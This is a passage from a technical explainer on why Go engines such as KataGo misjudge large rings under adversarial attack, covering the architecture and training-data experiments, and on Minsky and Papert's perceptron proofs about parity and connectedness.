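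The team ran nine versions of KataGo's network, without search, on the first of the two real-game positions. Two of the versions had already trained on ring positions. The more recent of these computed much the same values as Latest, the version the adversary had beaten, up to about layer 11. Their values then diverged, slowly at first and much more from around layers 21 and 22. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed between them across the entire board.

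The same channels stood out when the team ran Latest alone and compared its values for a closed ring and a broken one. They did not stand out in the control pair. They stood out less strongly in the live-ring pair, where the group was safe on both boards. The channels therefore seem to respond at least partly to the loop itself, and not only to a change of verdict from alive to dead.

The differences appear at a depth compatible with Wu's account. In the study, each layer number corresponds to one block, so by layer 21 a count could have travelled about 40 points, or twice around a ring of 20. But any other judgement that takes many layers to form could also produce a late difference.

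A signal that covers the whole board looks more like a result computed from earlier layers than a running count, which should appear on the stones of the ring. Wang and colleagues suggest that the layer-26 channels may not be the root cause, since other differences appear earlier. They found no earlier channels with comparable differences across the board, but a tally confined to 20 or 30 of the board's 361 points would not produce such differences. They also did not test whether the layer-26 channels contribute to the error by changing their values and checking whether it disappeared.

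*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* identifies a very small set of components in Leela Zero's network that are causally responsible for how it evaluates ladders, another long-range pattern in Go. In a ladder, one player chases the other by threatening capture move after move, often diagonally across the board, and a single distant stone can decide the outcome.

No published study has done the same for rings. Haoxing Du, who worked on Leela Zero's network, wrote in the discussion with Wu that a group of researchers had looked into a problem related to liberty counting but hadn't got very far. Du still expected that a rough explanation of the ring attack would not be hard to find. Ju and colleagues later published attention maps from a game with a ring. The maps show which points their network draws on, but not how a miscount arises.

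Wu was over 70% confident that his account is qualitatively right, even if some details are wrong or other effects also contribute. That figure covers both the tendency of convolutional networks to learn simple relays and the shortage of large rings in the training data. He thought the result for transformers could go either way. The vision transformer in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* was also vulnerable, so 3×3 filters can't be a necessary part of the explanation.

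## Does a different architecture or different training data remove the blind spot?

Neither change has removed the blind spot so far, though both seem to make it smaller. Wu's explanation is that convolution makes it easy for a network to judge a group by passing totals from stone to stone, and that the training games contain too few large rings to expose the resulting mistakes. If convolution is the main cause, an engine built on attention should judge rings well even if it trained on few of them. If the shortage of examples is the main cause, that engine should fail too, while a convolutional engine that trains on enough rings should learn to judge them correctly.

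### A Go engine without convolution

For *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng, Kellin Pelrine and their colleagues replaced the convolutional layers of KataGo's network with a 16-layer vision transformer. They kept KataGo's output layers and its inputs, which include marks on groups that are short of liberties. The transformer divides the board into patches of 2×2 points.

The engine learned only from games played by transformers, so it can't have picked up the misjudgement from a convolutional engine. The team began with a 4-layer network, then moved to 8 and 16 layers, and each larger network first trained on games that the smaller ones had played. Training took about 563 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor, a few percent of the computing used to train the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues beat.

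The team estimates the engine's Elo rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move and 3,974 with 65,536. The highest rating any human had reached was 3,877. The engine peaked at ninth place on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals.

The professional Ryan Li won the other game with the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening. *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that earlier engines were known to misplay it, and that Wu fixed this in KataGo by adding hand-made positions to its training. The transformer was trained without those positions and seems to have developed the same weakness. This is only one game, but it shows how a gap in the training data can produce the same flaw in two very different networks.

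The transformer engine was also vulnerable to ring attacks. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games when the engine used 512 visits, though a novice-level player should win none. The team then trained the adversary against the transformer for another 409 days of computing. After that, it won 78% of games even when the engine used 65,536 visits, 32 times as many as it had faced in training. Pelrine also beat the engine by hand at 65,536 visits, and found this attack the easiest of the team's new ring attacks to carry out.

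The transformer remained highly vulnerable on a 13×13 board, much as the convolutional KataGo had been on 12×12. Rings are shorter on small boards, so this is evidence against the explanation that sixteen layers are too few to follow a long ring and that a deeper transformer could succeed. The team also built a ring position by hand on an 11×11 board. Black was winning, but the transformer with 512 visits put White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits the engine judged the original position correctly too, so the mistake lay in the network's first judgement, and a little more search could correct it in this position.

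As a control, the team trained a ten-block convolutional network in the same way. It was about as strong as the 8-layer transformer, and the adversary trained against the 16-layer transformer beat it easily too. Both kinds of network became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of recovering as they grew stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength, which the team takes as a hint that transformers may be "marginally more robust".

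*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* concludes that these results rule out convolution as the cause and leave self-play as a likely candidate. An engine that only plays opponents that are equally strong and evaluate positions the same way may explore little. For example, if the network wrongly rates large rings as safe, the side that could capture a ring doesn't try, because it relies on the same rating, and the game ends without any evidence of the error.

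The experiment shows that a network can have the blind spot without convolution, but not that convolution contributes nothing. A transformer can also learn to attend mainly to neighbouring stones and pass totals along a group, as Wu suspects convolutional networks do. The case that self-play causes the blind spot is weaker still, because it rests on elimination. Every engine in the study learned through self-play, so the study has no comparison without it. The paper leaves open whether the fault lies with deep learning more generally and whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

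### A network that mixes convolution and attention

Ju and colleagues got a more encouraging result by combining convolutional and transformer blocks. They compared networks of six blocks on a 9×9 board, each playing 2,000 games against early KataGo networks with two seconds per move. A purely convolutional network won 54.6% of its games and a pure transformer won 39.9%. The best design, which repeated a pattern of two convolutional blocks and one transformer block, won 60.8%. A design that began with a transformer block won only 43.9%, apparently because a network needs to extract local patterns before it can relate them across the board. The results of a pure transformer may therefore understate what attention can do in Go.

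Two ten-block networks were trained for the full 19×19 board, one purely convolutional and one with three transformer blocks among seven convolutional ones. Both learned by imitating the same million games between strong human players on the Tygem server, with no self-play.

The ring test used 24 games that Wang and colleagues' adversary had played against KataGo. The two networks first predicted who would own each point at the end, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Predicting 0 everywhere would give an error of 1, and predicting the wrong owner with full confidence everywhere would give 4. The convolutional network was therefore confidently wrong much of the time. The mixed network did far better, but its average error was still no lower than if it had predicted 0 everywhere.

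Each network then played 30 games against the adversary from each of the 24 openings, all of which already contained a ring. Over these 720 games per network, the adversary beat the convolutional network 70.44% of the time and the mixed network 23.91%. The published margins of error, about three percentage points, match a calculation that treats all 720 games as independent. The real uncertainty is larger because the 30 games from each opening share the same ring, but a gap of 46 points is still unlikely to be due to chance.

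The mixed network was also better at ladders, the long diagonal chases. Ju and colleagues collected 1,655,000 ladders from the human games, half of which ended in escape. They froze each trained network and trained a small added output to predict, from the network's internal values, whether the chased stones would escape. On 166,500 new ladders, accuracy was 59.15% for the convolutional network and 80.01% for the mixed one. Predictions between −0.5 and 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, counted as errors, so some of the gain may come from more confident predictions. Even so, the mixed network evidently carried more usable information about what lay at the far end of the chase.

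### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Adding attention to convolution cut the losses by two thirds in one study, while replacing convolution altogether left an engine losing 78% of its games in the other. The most important difference is the opponent. The 78% comes from an adversary that had trained against the transformer, and the 23.91% from one that had never trained against the mixed network. The original adversary had beaten the transformer in only 2.5% of games, so a low loss rate against an old attack says little about what a new one could do. (The two low figures are not directly comparable either, because the mixed network started with a ring already on the board and the transformer did not.)

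The choice of openings also favours the mixed network. The openings come from games where the adversary exploited a convolutional KataGo, so they tend to be hard for convolutional networks. A mixed network might have just as many weaknesses involving rings, but in different positions, which only an adversary trained against it could find.

Size and strength also differ. The ten-block networks played at about the level of early KataGo networks of similar size, far below the transformer engine with 65,536 visits. A gain at that level may not carry over to a much stronger engine.

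But Ju and colleagues trained both of their networks on the same games for the same number of steps, so the difference between the networks must come from their design. Attention seems to help a network generalise to rings from whatever examples it has, at least for the kinds of ring in those 24 games.

The study's convolutional network never played itself, yet it misjudged the rings with high confidence and lost most of its games to a novice-level opponent. Although the study did not set out to test self-play, this result shows that the blind spot can arise without it, just as the transformer engine shows that it can arise without convolution. Large rings were presumably rare in both networks' training games, since strong human players seldom build them either. This shortage of examples is the only suspected cause that the two failures share.

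### Adding rings to the training games

If the main problem is a shortage of rings in the training data, adding them should help. KataGo has done this for years. In December 2022, Wu began to start 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the adversary's attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found other kinds of ring. KataGo still played both sides, so no outside opponent showed it the right moves. After several hundred million training steps, the original adversary's win rate had fallen sharply. So self-play can teach a network about rings when games start from them, but it fails to reach such positions by itself.

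This defence worked much less well against new attacks. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against a KataGo network from May 2023, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng's team then trained that adversary further against a network from December 2023. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. By May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, but the team trained another adversary, which won 75%. This last round of training took 293 days of computing, less than 1% of the computing used to train the KataGo network that the adversary beat.

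The table gives the win rates of a ring adversary trained against each engine. If several were trained against the same engine, the table shows the one that held up best when the engine searched more. The last column compares the total compute used to create each adversary, including the earlier adversaries it was developed from, with the total used to create the engine.

| Engine | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits | Attacker's share of computing |
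|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | not given | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |

The rising numbers for KataGo don't mean that it was getting worse at rings, because each row has a different adversary and some happened to find better attacks than others. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network made nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that few ways to attack it were left. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat that network by hand with the same method, at 512 visits. The later adversary used a bigger, oblong ring, and with that method Pelrine beat the same network on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

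One new attack, which doesn't use a ring, gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it won far less often when KataGo searched more. After Wu added examples to the training, it won none of 200 games. The mistake happens within a few moves in a small area, so neither limited reach nor loops can explain it. Rare combinations of familiar shapes and rules can evidently cause blind spots even where the relevant property is local.

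### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's defence relied on people to find and write down the dangerous positions. Tseng's team tried to automate this. Starting from the network that Wang and colleagues had beaten, they trained it until it could defend against the current adversary, then trained the adversary until it could beat the network again, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each defensive round, 18% of the games were against the adversary, which exposed the network to far more rings than KataGo's training ever did. The rest were self-play, which preserved the network's general strength.

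The engine quickly learned to beat each attack it trained on, winning more than 95% of those games with 256 visits, and it kept beating the earlier adversaries. But it rarely won 100% of games, even against an opponent that plays terribly. The final engine was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original at 4,096 visits, but still far stronger than any human.

The ninth adversary then beat it in 59% of games at the same setting. All nine attacked rings but varied the details. The second built a very large group inside the ring, while the next few kept the inner group small. The seventh and eighth added kos, small fights in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone. The ninth used a compact diamond of stones in the middle. A human would defend against all of these in much the same way, usually by capturing the inner group before the ring runs out of liberties.

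The team also tested the final engine against an attacker that had not taken part in these rounds. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had discovered rings, and trained it against the engine. This adversary also found a ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits.

This attack uses a shape called a bamboo joint, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap. The opponent normally can't separate them, because blocking one of the two connections across the gap leaves the other. The adversary gets the engine to build a ring containing several bamboo joints, surrounds it, and then threatens to cut one of them. The engine makes the normal connecting move, which fills one of the ring's last liberties, and loses the whole ring. Connecting is nearly always the right local move, but it fails here because the rest of the group has so few liberties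 left.

More search gave the final engine protection against this attack. At 4,096 visits the adversary won 4% of games, and the win rate of another newly trained ring adversary fell to 5%, from 91% at 512 visits. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a project summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that the new attacks took more computing to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo. That seems to be true mainly when the engine searches deeply. At 256 visits, the bamboo-joint adversary won over 60% of its games after about 500 days of computing, less than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit the undefended network.

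This method also has difficulty covering every weakness because each one must be found before it can be repaired, and finding it takes much more computing. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 days of computing, and training the adversaries took 5,114.

### One family with many members

Wu thinks these repeated failures against ring attacks are better understood as samples from one enormous family than as a long list of separate weaknesses. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he points out that even ordinary races between groups vary in a huge number of ways. The groups may have many liberties or few, and may share some of them. Their eyes may be large or small, there may be a ko, and three or four groups may be fighting at once.

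Self-play explores these combinations well for ordinary groups because such fights are common. But little of that knowledge seems to carry over when one of the groups is a ring, so the network has to learn many of the same combinations again. Just ten yes-or-no features would give 1,024 kinds of ring, before counting differences in size and shape. An adversary needs only one kind that the network still gets wrong and has little incentive to search for others after finding it, so the attack it ends up with is partly due to chance.

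The results fit this account quite well. Training an engine on one kind of ring usually protects it against similar rings, but not against every kind of ring. Different defences also leave some of the same weaknesses. The ninth adversary from the rounds of attack and defence had never trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, yet it beat that network in 36% of games at 4,096 visits.

Teaching the network to distrust all rings wouldn't work either, because some of them live as two-headed dragons. Wu describes a rule of thumb for judging an eye in the middle of the board. If the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to the eye, it is usually false and will not last. Both eyes of a two-headed dragon can look false by this rule, so a network that relied on it would misjudge some living rings as dead, the opposite of the mistake the adversary exploits. The network therefore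 has to learn when a ring is safer than it looks as well as when it is weaker.

Humans usually pick up the idea after a few examples. Wu says that networks seem to need many examples across many combinations, and even then are only mostly correct. KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but Wu still calls the underlying problem unsolved. In *go lives* (2026), the Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that the obvious ring attacks on KataGo no longer work, but that other exploitable patterns probably exist. Morse was speaking from experience and did not report a new test.

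### KataGo becomes a transformer

KataGo has since moved to transformers. The project published its first official release that supports them on 29 July 2026, and described the new networks on its training site as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. On 25 August, it uploaded the first transformers to its main training run and announced that self-play would soon switch to them. In September, it reported that training problems were probably still holding them back. The strongest network on the site is now a transformer.

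Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks on rings. A good result would be hard to interpret, because the new networks come from the same training run, which has included hand-written ring positions since December 2022. The first transformers also came out before self-play switched to transformers, so they must have learned from games played by older networks. If the new networks judge rings better than the 2022 network did, the reason could be attention, years of extra examples, or greater overall strength.

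Comparing one of the transformers with a late convolutional network from the same run would be more informative, because the two would have seen similar data. The test would need new kinds of ring, since both networks might score well on familiar ones only because the hand-written positions covered them. A bad result would be easier to interpret than a good one. If a newly trained adversary regularly beat the transformer, attention and several years of ring examples would not be enough, even together, to remove the blind spot.

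### An experiment that would separate the causes

The cleanest test would be to train four engines from scratch, two convolutional and two using attention, perhaps in the mixed design that worked best for Ju and colleagues. One engine of each kind would learn from ordinary self-play, and the other would start a fixed share of its games from ring positions. All four would take the same inputs, and the researchers would compare them at equal playing strength.

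Comparing the engines would require two measurements. The first is how well each network judges loops, tested on ring positions of kinds that none of the engines had trained on, each paired with a nearly identical position in which the ring is broken. This test would not depend on whether an opponent can lure the network into building a loop. The second is the win rate of a new adversary trained against each engine with the same amount of computing, since testing a new engine only against an old adversary can make it look safer than it is.

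If convolution is the main cause, the attention engine should do much better than the convolutional one even without added rings. If the shortage of examples is the main cause, both engines trained without added rings should fail, and adding rings should improve both by about the same amount. A third possibility is that every network needs to see some rings, but one with attention needs fewer or generalises further. Existing results fit this best, since the pure transformer failed without added rings and the mixed network did better than a convolutional one on the same games. Repeating the experiment with several proportions of ring games would test it directly.

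The researchers could isolate the effect of self-play by training a fifth engine on a fixed collection of games by other players, with rings as rare as in ordinary self-play. If this engine made the same errors as the self-play engines, the rarity of rings would be enough to explain the errors.

None of this would take an unusual amount of computing by the standards of earlier work. The transformer engine and the adversary retrained to beat it together took about 970 days of computing. Four such pairs would take roughly 3,900 days, less than Tseng's team used to train the adversaries for its nine rounds.

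## What did Minsky and Papert prove about parity and connectedness?

Minsky and Papert proved that a single weighted vote among tests on the points of a grid can decide parity only if at least one test covers every point. They also proved that deciding connectedness takes larger and larger tests as the grid grows. These limits hold for any choice of weights, but only for a machine far simpler than a Go engine.

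### Weighted votes and the order of a property

A perceptron, in Minsky and Papert's definition, is a weighted vote of partial tests. Let $X$ be the set of black squares on a grid. Each partial test $\varphi$ depends on some of the squares and gives 1 or 0. The perceptron accepts the figure if

$$\sum_{\varphi}\alpha_\varphi\,\varphi(X) > \theta$$

where $\alpha_\varphi$ is the weight of test $\varphi$ and $\theta$ is a threshold. The designer fixes the tests in advance, and training sets only the weights and the threshold.

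If the tests were unrestricted, a weighted vote could decide any property, because one of the tests could be the property itself. Minsky and Papert therefore limited the number of squares each test may depend on. They defined the order of a property as the smallest $k$ for which some weighted vote can decide it using tests that each depend on at most $k$ squares.

"More than ten squares are black" has order 1, since it can be computed with a weight of 1 on every square and a threshold of 10. "Exactly $M$ squares are black" has order 2. It can be computed with a weight of $2M-1$ on each black square and $-2$ on each pair of black squares. For a figure with $N$ black squares, the total minus $M^2$ is $-(N-M)^2$, which is negative unless $N=M$.

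A mask is a test that gives 1 if all the squares in a chosen set are black and 0 otherwise. Any other test is a weighted sum of masks on the same squares, so the proofs only need to cover masks. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for black and 0 for white, the test "the first is black and the second is white" equals $x_1(1-x_2) = x_1 - x_1x_2$, which is one mask minus another.

### Why parity needs a test that covers everything

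Suppose a vote of masks with at most $K$ squares each decides parity on a grid of $n$ squares. Shuffling the squares doesn't change how many are black, so the vote must still be right after any shuffle. For any given picture, the totals from all possible shuffles are therefore on the same side of the threshold, and so is their average. This means the averaged vote also decides parity, and all masks of the same size have the same weight in it.

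A figure with $N$ black squares satisfies $\binom{N}{j}$ masks of size $j$, since that is the number of ways to choose $j$ of its black squares. With $\beta_j$ as the shared weight of those masks, and the threshold moved to the left as $\beta_0$, the combined vote becomes

$$P(N) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 N + \beta_2\frac{N(N-1)}{2} + \dots + \beta_K\binom{N}{K}$$

This is a polynomial of degree at most $K$ in $N$, the number of black squares. It must be positive when $N$ is odd and negative when $N$ is even. A small shift of the threshold removes any ties at zero. So the polynomial changes sign $n$ times as $N$ runs from 0 to $n$. A polynomial of degree $K$ can change sign at most $K$ times, so $K$ is at least $n$. A single test on all $n$ squares is enough, so the order of parity is exactly $n$.

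With three squares, let single squares have weight $u$, pairs $v$ and the triple $w$. The totals for zero, one, two and three black squares are

$$T_0 = 0,\quad T_1 = u,\quad T_2 = 2u+v,\quad T_3 = 3u+3v+w$$

Choosing $u=1$, $v=-2$ and $w=4$ gives totals of 0, 1, 0 and 1, so a threshold of ½ decides parity. Without the triple, $w$ is zero, and $3T_1+T_3$ always equals $T_0+3T_2$ because both come to $6u+3v$. Deciding parity would require both odd totals to be above the threshold $\theta$ and both even totals to be at or below it. Then $3T_1+T_3$ would be above $4\theta$ and $T_0+3T_2$ would be at or below $4\theta$, so the two could not be equal, and therefore no choice of $u$ and $v$ works.

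For larger grids, the weights 1, −2 and 4 continue to double in size and switch sign with each extra square in the mask. On a 5×5 grid the vote has 33,554,431 masks, and the largest weight is 16,777,216. Minsky and Papert proved that any vote of masks that decides parity must include every mask, and that the weights must grow at least this fast if the totals for odd and even figures are to stay a fixed distance apart. Storing the weights takes twice as much space as a list of all the figures with an even count.

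This also limits training in practice. The perceptron's learning rule changes weights in small steps, so the largest weight alone would need millions of corrections on the 5×5 grid. Minsky and Papert call it vacuous to rely on the rule's guarantee of eventual success, since a machine that tried every possible setting in turn would also eventually succeed.

### One black square in every row

Connectedness takes more work because not every shuffle preserves it. Minsky and Papert restricted the problem to figures where many shuffles do.

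For example, a grid might have seven rows and four columns, with rows 1, 3, 5 and 7 black and each square in rows 2, 4 and 6 either colour. The figure is connected exactly when each of these last three rows contains at least one black square to link the bars above and below. Shuffling the squares within one of the three rows doesn't change whether the figure is connected, and neither does swapping two of the rows. After averaging over all these rearrangements, a vote of order 2 can depend on only three numbers: how many black squares the three rows contain, how many pairs of them share a row, and how many pairs are in different rows.

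One figure has four, one and one black squares in its three rows, and another has three, three and none. Both have six squares, six pairs within a row and nine pairs across rows, so the vote gives them the same total. But the first figure is connected and the second is in two pieces, so connectedness on this small grid has an order of at least 3.

The general version is the "one-in-a-box" theorem, which concerns $m$ separate boxes of $4m^2$ squares each. Minsky and Papert proved that the property "every box contains at least one black square" has order at least $m$.

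Suppose masks of at most $K$ squares are enough. Averaging over shuffles within each box turns the vote into a polynomial $Q(x_1,\dots,x_m)$ of degree at most $K$, where $x_i$ is the number of black squares in box $i$. It must be positive when all the counts are above zero, and zero or negative when any count is zero. A polynomial in many variables is hard to handle, so Minsky and Papert made all the counts depend on a single number $t$:

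$$x_i = \bigl(t-(2i-1)\bigr)^2$$

With three boxes, the counts are as follows.

| $t$ | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Every box occupied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 25 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 16 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | no |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 0 | no |
| 6 | 25 | 9 | 1 | yes |

Every odd $t$ empties one box, and every even $t$ leaves at least one black square in each. The counts never exceed $4m^2$ (36 here), so every row of the table describes a real figure. The answer switches six times, or $2m$ times in general. The substitution squares $t$, which at most doubles the degree, so $Q$ has degree at most $2K$ in $t$. Therefore $2K$ is at least $2m$, and $K$ is at least $m$.

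The box problem can be turned into a connectedness problem on a grid of $2m+1$ rows with $4m^2$ squares each, where the odd rows are black and each even row is a box. The figure is connected exactly when every box has a black square, so any vote that decides connectedness on the grid also solves the box problem. Fixing the colours of some squares cannot make the tests more complex, so connectedness, like the box problem, has order at least $m$. The five-row snake is a figure of this kind with two boxes, although its rows are shorter than the theorem requires.

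This argument shows that the order grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of squares. Minsky and Papert soon improved this bound to the square root. They found that on a grid whose opposite edges join, the order grows in proportion to the number of squares. The 1969 book says that on a 100×100 grid of that kind, the tests must each cover many hundreds of points.

Another of their proofs links connectedness to parity. D. Huffman suggested drawing an electrical circuit with $n$ switches that is in one piece exactly when an even number of switches are on. A perceptron that could tell whether the drawing is connected would also compute the parity of the switches, so at least one of its tests would have to depend on all of them. But the drawing grows exponentially with $n$, so this proof gives a much weaker bound.

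### Tests that cover only a small area

In a diameter-limited perceptron, each test can depend on any number of squares, provided they all lie within a region of some fixed diameter.

Such a machine can recognise a single triangle. It counts corners, gives an enormous penalty to anything that is neither a corner nor part of a straight edge or a plain area, and accepts the figure if the total is below four, though it also accepts a blank grid. But it can't recognise a figure of exactly one black square. Adding a black square to a blank grid must push the total over the threshold, wherever the square is. If two black squares are far apart, no test covers both, so each adds as much as it would alone. The total is again over the threshold, so the machine wrongly accepts the figure. A vote of order 2 can recognise a single black square because it can use pairs of squares at any distance.

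Four pictures are enough to show that a diameter-limited perceptron cannot compute connectedness. They use the five-row snake, stretched to several hundred columns so that no test covers both ends. In each picture, black bars fill rows 1, 3 and 5. At each end, one more black square joins the middle bar to either the top bar (in row 2) or the bottom bar (in row 4).

| Left link | Right link | Result |
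|---|---|---|
| row 4 | row 2 | connected |
| row 2 | row 4 | connected |
| row 2 | row 2 | the bottom bar is loose |
| row 4 | row 4 | the top bar is loose |

The vote's total is the sum of contributions from tests near the left end, tests near the right end, and all the other tests. The last contribution is the same in all four pictures. The two connected pictures together use each left link once and each right link once, and so do the two disconnected pictures, so both pairs have the same combined total. If both connected pictures are above the threshold, at least one disconnected picture must be too, and the perceptron misclassifies it.

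Vilfan (1972), in *The Complexity of Finite Functions*, considered a machine that slides a small window over the grid, counts how often each pattern appears in it, and can then perform any computation on the counts. Even this machine can't recognise connectedness. In the original 5×5 snake, moving the link at the left end from row 4 to row 2 turns the snake into a ring with a loose bar below it. Every 2×2 pattern appears equally often in both figures, so no computation on those counts can distinguish them. The same argument works for larger windows if the figures are enlarged.

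### Pieces minus holes

There is one exception. Local tests can't count the pieces of a figure or its holes, but they can count the difference:

$$\text{pieces} - \text{holes} = \text{black squares} - \text{adjacent pairs} + \text{full } 2\times 2 \text{ blocks}$$

A hole is a white region that the figure encloses, and white squares that touch at a corner count as part of the same region. A chain of ten squares has nine adjacent pairs, and 10 − 9 = 1. Joining the chain's ends into a ring adds a pair but no square, so the result drops to 0. Four squares in a 2×2 block also form a loop, but the loop has no hole inside, so the formula adds 1 back for each block.

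| Figure | Squares | Adjacent pairs | Full blocks | Difference | Pieces | Holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring around the border of a 6×6 square | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same ring with one square missing | 19 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Solid 3×3 square | 9 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5×5 snake | 17 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring with a loose bar | 17 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last two rows show why this doesn't determine whether a figure is connected. The loose bar adds a piece, the ring adds a hole, and the two cancel out.

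A vote can test whether the difference is above some number by using masks of one, two and four squares, so the order of that test is at most 4. Minsky and Papert's 1967 paper derives from the same formula that "one piece or a hole" has order 2. Strictly, the formula gives a slightly different property, that there is at most one more piece than there are holes. An order of 2 also seems too low for tests of this kind on a square grid, as these two figures show:

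```
.........#
....###.#.
##..##....

.....#...#
.##.###...
##........
```

Both figures have nine squares and, for every distance and direction, the same number of pairs of squares. On a grid whose opposite edges join, an order-2 vote averaged over all shifts of the figure depends only on these counts, so it gives both figures the same total. But the first figure has four pieces and the second has three, and neither has a hole, so order 2 is not enough to test whether the number of pieces minus the number of holes is above three. On a large grid of this kind, that test must have order 3 or 4. Vilfan cites the 1969 book for this result but describes the order only as bounded, meaning that it doesn't grow with the grid.

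A topological property is one that stays the same when a figure stretches or bends without tearing or joining. According to Vilfan's summary of the book, the only topological properties with bounded order are those that depend only on the number of pieces minus the number of holes.

If a figure is known to have no holes, the number of pieces minus the number of holes is just the number of pieces. Doroudi (2025) notes in *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities* that a perceptron can judge whether such a figure is connected, which surprised Minsky and Papert at first. Doroudi suggests that people may be able to see at a glance anything that a perceptron can compute. If so, they should be able to learn to solve a flat maze without moving their eyes, which is hard to believe.

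### A step-by-step method that needs little memory

Connectedness is easy for a machine that can work in steps. Minsky and Papert's 1967 paper gives a method for figures with regular outlines that don't touch the edge of the grid:

1. Go through the squares in a fixed sequence, such as row by row, until the first black one.
2. Continue, and pause at every black square that comes directly after a white one. Such a square lies on an edge of the figure.
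3. Follow that edge around. If it leads to a square that came earlier in the sequence, the edge belongs to a piece that the scan has already met, so go back and continue the scan. If it returns to its starting point without reaching an earlier square, it is the outline of a new piece, and the figure is disconnected.
4. If the scan reaches the last square, the figure is connected.

The scan handles rings correctly. When it crosses the hole and reaches the far side, it follows the inner edge to a square it has already passed, which shows that both sides belong to the same piece.

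The method stores only two positions, one for the scan and one for the trace along the edge. On a grid of $n$ squares, that takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits, which is 40 bits for a million squares and 18 for a Go board. The method is also fast, because it never examines a square more than three times. Minsky and Papert were quite sure that no method could use less memory, but they had no proof. Parity needs even less memory, just one position and one bit for whether the count so far is odd or even.

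Parity and connectedness require little computation, but they are hard to decide with independent tests that cannot use one another's results. Minsky and Papert concluded that connectedness has "an inherently serial character".

### What they knew and guessed about more layers

All these theorems concern machines with one layer of trained weights. In 1967 Minsky and Papert also discussed a two-layer machine built by the physicist A. Gamba, in which each partial test is itself a weighted vote over all the squares. It handles parity easily. Let $[N>j]$ be 1 if more than $j$ squares are black and 0 otherwise. Then the number of black squares is odd exactly when

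$$[N>0]-[N>1]+[N>2]-\dots\pm[N>n-1] > 0$$

The sum is $1-1+1=1$ for three black squares and $1-1=0$ for two. On the 5×5 grid, 25 votes with weights of 1 or −1 replace more than 33 million masks.

A second layer also makes it easy to combine two conditions. Minsky and Papert had proved that joining two properties of order 1 with "and" can produce a property of arbitrarily high order. *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons* (Bruce and Easdown, 1992) repaired a gap in the book's proof. In the paper's example, the two conditions are that most of the squares in one region are black and that most of the squares in another are black. A single vote using one-square tests can check either condition, but no fixed order is enough to check whether both hold for regions of every size. A two-layer machine needs one inner vote for each region and an outer vote that requires both to succeed.

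Minsky and Papert conjectured that, to compute connectedness, Gamba's machine would need nearly as many inner votes as there are closed curves on the grid, a number that grows exponentially. Their methods couldn't prove this, because each inner vote already covers every square, so a limit on order is uninformative. They admitted that they didn't understand multi-layer machines very well. DeLiang Wang's *On Connectedness* (2000) reports that the book's 1988 edition still claimed that extra layers don't help with connectedness. Wang found this plausible but noted that no general analysis supported it.

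Wang's solution was a network that runs over time, in which each square has an oscillator, a unit that switches regularly between active and silent. The oscillators of neighbouring black squares synchronize with each other, while a unit connected to the whole grid desynchronizes separate groups. After a few cycles, each piece of the figure is active at a different moment, so the number of bursts per cycle shows whether there is more than one piece. The links between squares are as local as those of a 3×3 filter, but the network can keep passing signals along them for as long as necessary.

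### How people read the book

*Perceptrons* showed serious limitations of one-layer networks, but many readers took it as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) retold the story as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky are the huntsman sent to kill Snow White and bring back her heart, but bring back a pig's heart instead. He also wrote that the book misleadingly suggested that one-layer networks were central to the whole approach.

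Papert admitted to "some hostility" behind the research, because he and Minsky thought practical projects with perceptrons were wasting money and effort. But he said their main aim was to find out which tasks suit which machines, and that more than half the book was about what perceptrons can do. He was also sceptical of the networks that had revived the field in the 1980s. One of them had needed 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle to learn to tell whether two inputs differ, which is parity for two points. Papert warned that little could be concluded about larger problems from results on such tiny ones.

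Lipton and Regan (2016) give a more technical reason for the misunderstanding in *Minsky The Theorist*. They describe Minsky and Papert's book as an early proof of limits on a broad class of circuits, published more than a decade before such results became common. A few extra layers can compute some functions that one layer can't, including parity, but without the later theory it was easy to assume otherwise.

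### What carries over to a deep Go network

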